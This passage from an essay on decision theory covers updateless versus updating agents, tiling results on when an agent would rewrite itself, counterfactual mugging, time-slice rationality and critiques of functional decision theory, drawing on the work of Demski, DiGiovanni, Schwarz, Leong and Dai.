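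Under *Fine-Grained Fairness*, pressing the real button has the same expected utility as pressing the dummy and paying on tails. The agent compares only the responses that the rewrite involves and can remain uncertain about the rest, whereas under Policy Fairness it compares complete policies.

Under *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*, she is certain that her response to each observation will be the one that UDT 1.0 rates highest, though she may not know which response that is.

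*Action Coordination* requires her to be certain that the response to tails that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair. Each pair combines a response to tails with an ordinary action the day before, meaning one that doesn't rewrite her. In the button game, this condition fails if she expects to press red, because red then looks best on its own while the best pair is green and green. It can hold if she assigns a probability above one third to pressing green on the other occasion. An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues keep in an appendix, assumes that learning one of her responses would never change which of the others was best. That assumption fails in the button game whatever she expects, because the best button to press on one occasion always depends on which she presses on the other.

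The last assumption is *Faith in Joint Argmax*, where "argmax" means the option that makes a quantity as large as possible. Suppose the best pair is worth V, and the agent imagines that she will respond to tails with the response from that pair, without being told which response that is. She must then expect at least V from taking the best ordinary action the day before.

In the mugging, the proof goes as follows.

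1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, pressing the real button is worth as much as pressing the dummy and paying on tails, which is $4,950.
2. The best pair is worth at least that much, because pressing the dummy and paying is one of the pairs.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, she expects no less from the best ordinary action combined with whichever response to tails belongs to the best pair.
4. By Action Coordination, that response is also the one that looks best on its own.
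5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, she is already certain that she will give the response that looks best on its own. Supposing that she will give it therefore adds nothing, and what remains is the expected utility of an ordinary action.

So some ordinary action the day before is worth at least as much as the real button. The $4,950 figure makes the example easier to follow, but the general proof doesn't depend on her paying.

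It comes close to using it, though. Demski and colleagues compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They admit that this almost violates the Vingean principle. Suppose the agent is sure that she will follow UDT 1.0, but finds the calculation hard and is only 99% confident that it will favour paying. If refusing is worth nothing, leaving the decision to her later self is worth

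0.99 × $4,950 = $4,900.50

and she would pay up to $49.50 to press the real button and settle the matter in advance. A modest doubt about her own arithmetic is enough to make her want to rewrite herself.

The proof also requires her to hold probabilities about her own expected utilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues had described a way to do this without contradiction, but no real computer could carry it out. The proof has another problem if she is certain that she won't press a button, because the formulas use her expected utility given that she presses it, which standard probability theory then leaves undefined. In *Coherent Care*, Demski treats a similar problem as a real defect in one version of evidential decision theory, where an unlucky prior can rule out a good action for no reason.

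Demski and colleagues describe all their results as "mathematical sketches". They expect later proofs to allow many more kinds of rewrite, but perhaps not all if the agent has to learn from experience. A permanent change has consequences forever, so the agent will not have seen them all at any finite time.

### Later attempts to weaken the assumptions

Demski has since written a second paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), which he describes in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) as an incremental improvement. The first paper treats self-modifying actions as a separate class and assumes that they always work. In the second, the agent thinks that any action has some chance of disrupting her computation. For example, a robot walking downstairs might fall and damage its circuits. In February 2026, Demski was still trying to choose an achievable next theorem.

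An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, starts with Faith in Joint Argmax, the assumption that comes closest to violating the Vingean principle. If the agent's expectation falls short of what this assumption requires by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly, then she expects to gain at most ε by rewriting herself. In the example with the hard calculation, the shortfall and the expected gain are both $49.50. Errors in Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure add to the total in the same way, and later steps in the proof don't magnify them.

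The paper then considers an agent who repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from the results. It claims to prove that, under certain conditions, her errors shrink towards zero on average, and so does any advantage she sees in rewriting herself. One condition is that her response to one observation gives her no evidence about her response to another. The paper gives an example of what can go wrong without this condition. The agent chooses between two actions, whose payoffs depend on how she responds to a second observation. The first action earns 0.9 with the better response and 0.2 with the worse one, while the second earns 0.8 and 0.1. The first action is better either way. But if she believes that the first action goes with the worse response and the second with the better one, she compares 0.2 with 0.8 and takes the second.

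The agent can do without that condition in two ways. She can settle for a policy in which the action she actually takes is best regardless of her response to the other observation. She then has no lasting reason to rewrite herself, but her policy may not be the best available. Or she can commit to trying every combination of ordinary responses infinitely often, though less and less frequently. This doesn't require any irreversible experiments on herself, because Fine-Grained Fairness lets her learn what a rewrite is worth by trying its look-alike together with the response the rewrite would have forced.

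These guarantees apply to averages over an unlimited number of rounds, so they don't cover someone who meets Omega only once. The paper still assumes that each rewrite changes a single response, and that the agent and her successor share the same probabilities. If the successor formed its beliefs separately, the agent would have to value the successor's decisions using probabilities that might differ from the successor's. The paper leaves that case open.

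## 2015 to 2026: does wanting to rewrite oneself show a fault in updating?

An updating agent who expects to meet Omega would pay almost $4,950 to become someone who hands over the $100, while an updateless agent sees nothing to gain by changing herself. Defenders of updating can accept both results, because they deny that wanting to control tomorrow's choice is a reason to think that choice will be mistaken.

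### Earlier and later selves as separate deciders

In 2015, the philosopher Brian Hedden defended *time-slice rationality*, the view that what is rational for a person at a given moment depends only on her state of mind at that moment. Anthony DiGiovanni has used this view to argue against requiring dynamic consistency. He treats the agent before the toss and the agent after it as two decision-makers who share most of their values but have different evidence, with no standpoint that both have to accept. The later agent may need to coordinate with the earlier one as she would with another person.

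On this view, a series of choices can guarantee a loss even if none of them is irrational. If Beauty accepts the Sunday bet and then the bets on waking, she loses $2 whichever way the coin lands. But each time she wakes, she is choosing only one bet, which is good by her own probabilities. In some problems, an earlier self who foresees a loss can avoid it by declining the first offer or by binding the later self. When she can do neither, DiGiovanni attributes the loss to her lack of power over the later self, not to a fault in the later self's reasoning.

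Suppose an agent is about to face the transparent boxes and resolves to take only the second one. She then sees a million dollars in it. If the resolution binds her, DiGiovanni thinks she was right to make it, and nobody needs updateless decision theory to explain why. But an intention usually doesn't oblige her later self to follow it, any more than one person's support for a social norm obliges everyone else to obey. She is already certain of the million, so leaving the thousand in the other box can't make it more likely.

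DiGiovanni doesn't think this releases people from all their intentions, even though there is always some delay between intending to do something and doing it. In most cases, he says, the person learns nothing relevant during the delay, or the intention already settles what she will do. He also thinks everyday resolutions are easier to keep. Someone who has made it to the gym may find exercising more appealing than going home, and someone who has promised to keep a secret doesn't want to tell it because her conscience would bother her. By contrast, he finds it hard to imagine seeing money in both boxes and feeling worse about taking all of it than about leaving some behind.

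An updateless theorist can say that the agent is choosing a policy, and that the policy of taking one box earns more. DiGiovanni replies that it earns more only on average under the prior, which leaves open what the boxes contain, while the agent already knows. Judging her by the prior therefore assumes what the updateless theorist has to show. The same reply applies to counterfactual mugging, where the $4,950 is an average that includes a branch the agent knows she isn't in. But judging her only by what she knows after tails is also circular, because it assumes that updating is right.

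In Parfit's hitchhiker, the hitchhiker in the desert would gladly set up a bomb that blows off her arm in the city unless she pays. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked why she wouldn't skip the bomb and just pay, which makes paying seem natural. DiGiovanni compares this to a case where the hitchhiker's mother, who values her daughter's survival as much as the daughter does, finds her in the city with the driver. The driver, who is too frail to hurt anyone, demands that the mother burn $5. It would be odd to ask why she doesn't just burn it. The comparison is less clear if the driver rescued the daughter only because he predicted that her mother would burn the money. In that case, anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay may well think the mother should burn the $5.

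Time-slice rationality leaves open how an agent should connect her acts with their results. One of DiGiovanni's readers described an agent who follows time-slice rationality and also accounts for logical dependence. This agent takes only the opaque box in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, takes both boxes in the transparent version, and refuses to pay Omega after tails.

DiGiovanni accepts that people might do well to convince themselves of updatelessness in advance. He worries that they then apply it where this reason doesn't hold, for example to facts that no earlier self was uncertain about. They may also mistake an intention to pay for a commitment, and give up money for a benefit that only a real commitment would have brought.

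### Rewards for irrationality

In 2021, Carlsmith pointed out that it can be rational to turn oneself into almost anything if someone powerful enough rewards it. If Omega pays millions to people who believe that Paris is in Ohio, acquiring that belief may be worthwhile even though it is false. He concluded that an argument from the wish to rewrite oneself has to specify which rewrites count. He still suspected that a good decision theory would involve following the policy one would have committed to without some of one's present information, rather than simply updating on all of it, though he found it very unclear which information to ignore.

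The fairness condition in the 2025 proofs excludes the example about Paris, because there Omega rewards a belief regardless of what the believer does. But a predictor can reward a pointless act and still be fair. Suppose it pays $10,000 today to anyone who will burn $100 tomorrow, and burning the money will have no other effect. An updateless agent burns the $100 and an updating agent doesn't, although today both would be glad to be someone who will. The payment depends only on what people will do, so the updating agent can't complain that the predictor is biased against her way of thinking. She can still say that burning $100 tomorrow would be irrational, even though it is worth arranging today that she will do it.

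### How well each theory's followers fare

Advocates of updateless theories often argue that agents who follow them end up better off. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares on functional decision theory, questioned this in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more than they would by taking one, whatever they see. People who take only one do better overall because their disposition makes them more likely to see a full box.

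Schwarz thinks it makes sense to count that effect when asking which agent an engineer should build to earn the most over its lifetime. But he isn't persuaded that the effect makes the recommended acts rational. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who will never be in a similar situation again. Functional decision theory tells her to refuse because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since she is already being blackmailed and cannot change that. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

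Even the engineer's answer depends on the environment. Someone might give worse options to followers of functional decision theory, though a fairness condition would exclude this. Schwarz describes a case that is harder to exclude. An agent knows that having a child would make her miserable. Her father faced the same choice, and she has reason to think he followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather be miserable than not exist. So the theory recommends having a child, and she has a much worse life than a causal decision theorist would have in her place.

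This recommendation depends on her ignoring the fact that she already exists and treating the theory's advice to her as also settling her father's choice. A causal decision theorist who chooses policies from a fixed prior does only the first. She would remain childless, because her policy has no effect on what her father did. The example therefore counts more against combining updatelessness with logical dependence than against updatelessness alone.

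Wei Dai gave another awkward case in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). Most agents in a population follow updateless or timeless decision theory, but a few are causal decision theorists, and nobody can tell which. The agents meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma once. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the game against a copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If one agent in ten is a causal decision theorist, the cooperators average 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, and the causal decision theorists average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1, or 2.8.

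The updateless agents earn less, but they have no reason to rewrite themselves as defectors. Each expects the other updateless agents to reason as she does, so if she defected, they would too, and she would get 1 instead of 1.8. The causal decision theorists don't want to change either. An agent can therefore approve of its own way of choosing even if it earns less than others.

Schwarz also suggests changing what the agent cares about, which would give some of the benefits of functional decision theory without giving up causal decision theory. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner and her clone each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If each cares about the other's sentence as much as her own, staying silent is never worse than confessing, and it reduces their combined sentence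 from ten years to two if the other also stays silent. Similarly, a blackmailer will leave someone alone if he knows she is too proud to give in.

An updating agent could prepare for Omega in the same way, by giving herself a desire to pay that outweighs the loss of $100. She would then pay after tails because she wanted to, and still update on everything she learned. So an agent who wants to change herself needn't want to stop updating. But a desire to pay Omega wouldn't help with other predictors. To handle them all, she would need something like a general desire to do whatever she would have committed to doing, and she would then behave much like an updateless agent.

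### Keeping faith with one's past self

A recent proposal takes nearly this view of the whole subject. Ordinary decision theory still determines which acts are rational, and a new field, commitment theory, covers the rest. A person makes one general commitment, like a Son of X's, to do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do. She can then pay Omega out of loyalty to her past self, much as a resolute agent keeps to a plan, and still agree that the payment is irrational by ordinary standards.

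The proposal applies this to a version of a problem by the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. Taking the right one will cover her home in glitter, which would take hours to clean up. A long-dead predictor put a bomb in the left box if it expected her to take the right one on seeing a bomb, and otherwise put nothing in it. She can see that the left box contains a bomb, and the predictor makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.

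Let D be how bad it is to burn to death and G how bad it is to clean up the glitter. A policy of taking the left box even with a bomb in it has an expected harm of D/10²⁴, while a policy of taking the right box has an expected harm of almost exactly G. The left box is therefore the better policy unless dying is at least a trillion trillion times as bad as cleaning. Under functional decision theory she should take it, and she burns to death. Many people find this absurd. Under commitment theory she should also take the left box, but as a terrible promise she has to keep, and nobody has to believe that dying is the rational choice.

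Whether people can make such a commitment is partly a question of psychology. The proposal compares the commitment to resolving to get up early, which DiGiovanni would probably consider much easier. It also argues that people have little to fear from predictions made before they committed, because hardly anyone has modelled them closely enough. Its author nevertheless prefers another framing and thinks this one ultimately fails, because no account can avoid metaphysics altogether.

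### Choosing a theory in advance

If paying Omega is a good commitment but an irrational act, it isn't obvious what calling it "irrational" adds. Abram Demski made a similar point in a 2019 discussion with Chris Leong. Leong was inclined to pay Omega but thought the usual reasons were inadequate for an agent who had no chance to commit in advance. If the reason for paying is that it does better on average, that reason already assumes the heads branch should count, which was the question.

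Demski answered that people who study decision theory are working out in advance how they would like to choose, while both results of the toss are still possible. They have a reason to reject any way of choosing that would make an agent want to commit to one action beforehand and then take a different one when the time comes. He compared this to planning a trip to a grocery store. It makes sense to set out and turn back on learning that the store is closed, but not to plan to go even if it is closed and then turn back for that reason.

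He also accused defenders of updating of arguing in a circle. If an evidential decision theorist asks which way of choosing will have the highest expected utility *by the standards she will have in each future situation*, the answer is evidential decision theory. Any theory could be justified by its own standards in this way. If she instead asks which will do best by her present expectations, the answer is updateless decision theory. Demski added that an agent who considers only tails has changed the problem, because without the possibility of heads, Omega is just a stranger asking for $100.

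Leong replied that one can also imagine meeting Omega right now, with no time to prepare. He argued that the problem requires only that heads *could* have happened, and that something that could have happened but didn't may be irrelevant. He suggested replacing the $100 with the agent's hand and the prize with her life. Demski still thought the trade was a good deal, since her life could just as well have been at stake. But he allowed that an agent who had not yet learned to handle such problems might reasonably refuse a few times, and that much of his argument fails for agents with limited reasoning ability.

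Demski gives a good reason to want a theory that requires agents to pay tomorrow. He also gives a reason to pay today only if a theory should be judged by the people who choose it in advance. A follower of time-slice rationality doesn't accept this. On that view, updating requires the agent to change herself before the toss and to refuse to pay after tails, but it never gives her conflicting instructions at the same time. Updating is inconsistent only if a theory must give the same verdict about the same act at both times.

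### A payment on either result

Leong wanted an argument that an updating agent would find harder to dismiss, so he used the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, the variant on the LessWrong wiki. In it, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives the usual $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. The agent has four possible policies, since it can pay or refuse on each result.

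| Policy | If the coin lands heads | If it lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

An updating agent who sees tails and treats her response to heads as fixed concludes that paying would only lose her $100. She reasons the same way if she sees heads, so she refuses in both cases and gets nothing. An updateless agent compares whole policies and pays in both cases.

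DiGiovanni's objection that the updateless theorist relies on the prior doesn't apply here, because paying on both results beats refusing on both however the coin lands, so the comparison needs no probabilities for heads and tails. A defender of time-slice rationality can reply that in any prisoner's dilemma, two strangers who both defect are each worse off than if both had cooperated, but that doesn't prove that either chose badly. The defender would treat the agent who sees heads and the agent who sees tails like those two strangers, although only one of the two agents exists.

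An evidential decision theorist can still pay for her own benefit, as a critic told Leong, if she treats her two responses as linked. After tails, paying is better for her if

P(would pay on heads | pays on tails) − P(would pay on heads | refuses on tails) > 0.01

and this seems very likely, since the two situations differ only in the side of the coin.

Leong conceded this and suggested making the problem less symmetrical, for instance by charging $200 on tails. But that only raises the threshold on tails to 0.02, and someone who would pay $100 for $10,000 would probably pay $200. To remove the connection completely, one has to stipulate that her response to one result is no evidence about her response to the other. An updating agent then refuses to pay on either result, while a policy of paying still earns $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails.

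Leong also identified a principle behind the usual refusal to pay in counterfactual mugging: whatever the agent knows before she chooses must stay true in every alternative she considers. In the two-sided problem, this principle fixes the result of the toss but not what she would have done on the other result. She can therefore accept the principle and still pay, by treating her two responses as linked. In the original problem, linking them doesn't help, because after tails the only reward is in the heads branch, which the principle excludes.

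The two-sided problem shows that ignoring what one would have done on the other result can leave one worse off on *both* results. It gives little support for paying in the original problem, where one has to weigh a loss on one result against a gain on the other, because it doesn't show that one should accept a loss on the actual result for the sake of the other.

In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong raised the cost of refusing. Omega asks for $1 and does $1 million of damage if it predicted that the agent would have refused on the other result. Paying on both results costs $1, and refusing on both costs $1 million. An evidential decision theorist now pays if refusing raises the probability that she would have refused on the other result by more than one in a million.

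One reader said he would refuse because the other result never happened, so the person who would have been punished doesn't exist. Others pointed out that the prediction is a fact about the actual world, so if he would refuse on either result, Omega predicts this correctly and punishes him. Another reader objected that Leong had turned a bribe into a threat, and that it may be wise to accept bribes but refuse to give in to threats. In reply, Leong stipulated that nobody would ever find out and that Omega would never do anything similar again. Someone else asked why a person who already accepts losing money to Omega should be persuaded by a larger loss. The new numbers make refusal less attractive, but they don't change the logical relation to the original problem.

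### Expected utility without updating

Leong built the refined version to attack *consequentialism*, which in decision theory means no longer caring, after an observation, about branches in which the observation would have been different. This sense is unrelated to the moral theory. Leong quotes Scott Garrabrant, who believes that every argument for expected utility depends on consequentialism. If he is right, updateless theorists have a problem too, because they reject consequentialism but use expected utility to show that paying is the better policy.

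The difficulty concerns the *independence axiom*, which is separate from the independence condition on observations. Under the axiom, an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds. Suppose an agent breaks the axiom. She prefers X to Y, but before a coin toss that gives her Z on heads, she plans to take Y on tails. If the coin lands tails and she ignores the heads branch, she switches to X. An opponent may be able to charge her for changing her mind.

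This argument for the axiom assumes both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. An updateless agent is dynamically consistent but not consequentialist. After the coin lands tails, she still considers the heads branch, so she takes Y as planned. Ihor Kendiukhov argues in *On The Independence Axiom* that dropping the axiom doesn't make an agent irrational or exploitable, and that the most reflectively stable agents may violate it.

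Vladimir Nesov goes further, arguing that preferences take the form of expected utility because an agent has to make many decisions that fit together. An agent that chooses a whole policy once makes only one decision, which has no others to fit with, so its preferences among policies could take almost any form. But Nesov also finds it natural to want an agent's separate actions to fit together in some way, and he treats this as a reason to question updatelessness.

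Some readers of Kendiukhov's essay disagreed that updateless agents violate the axiom. UDT 1.1 ranks policies by expected utility, so its preferences among policies obey the axiom even if its individual actions seem not to. This is true of the theory as Dai wrote it, but it doesn't explain why a policy should have to maximise expected utility. Dai has said that his original use of expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics was a placeholder.

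Whether an updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging depends on how she ranks policies. If she ranks them by their worst outcome, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so she plans to refuse. After tails her ranking is the same, so she never wants to rewrite herself. Reflective consistency alone therefore doesn't favour paying Omega. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, the same agent would pay whether the coin landed heads or tails, because that policy has the best worst outcome. It also has the highest average if the coin is fair.

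### Dai's doubts about his own theory

By 2023, Dai was no longer sure that updateless decision theory was on the right track. He thought its advocates might have interested more philosophers by presenting it as evidence that decision theory is harder than anyone had realised, rather than as a clear advance. Several of the open problems he listed directly concern the wish to rewrite oneself.

One is that people seem to have *indexical* values, which refer to the person who holds them, such as caring about what happens to *me*. Suppose a woman with such values is about to be copied. Beforehand, she may care equally about both people who will wake up, but afterwards each will care only about herself. She would therefore like to arrange in advance for either of them to give up $1 whenever this would earn the other $100, though later neither would want to. The conflict comes from her values,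 so a fixed prior doesn't remove it. Dai's theory avoids it by giving the agent a utility function over complete histories of the world, which can't depend on which person in them is "me". A person with indexical values would need to give them up or accept that she will sometimes want to rewrite herself.

Updateless theorists also tend to treat different rules for self-locating probability as different preferences about how much each copy's welfare should count. Dai asks whether this is correct and, if it is, where those preferences come from. Beauty can't decide how to bet just by asking which policy she prefers if her preference already depends on how she counts her awakenings.

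Dai's theory is also hard for people to apply because it treats the agent as a program that can read its own source code. Such a program could in principle prove that another program will give the same answer. People have no comparable description of themselves, so it is unclear what they should infer from their own choices about anyone else's.

Even a program would need a way to reason about what would follow if it gave an answer that it doesn't give. In the usual logic of mathematics, anything follows from a false mathematical statement. So, as Schwarz points out, supposing that functional decision theory recommends something it doesn't would imply that the second box is empty, that it contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square. Dai lists the same gap among his unsolved problems. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory by then, and he knew of no definitive solution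 to any problem on his list.
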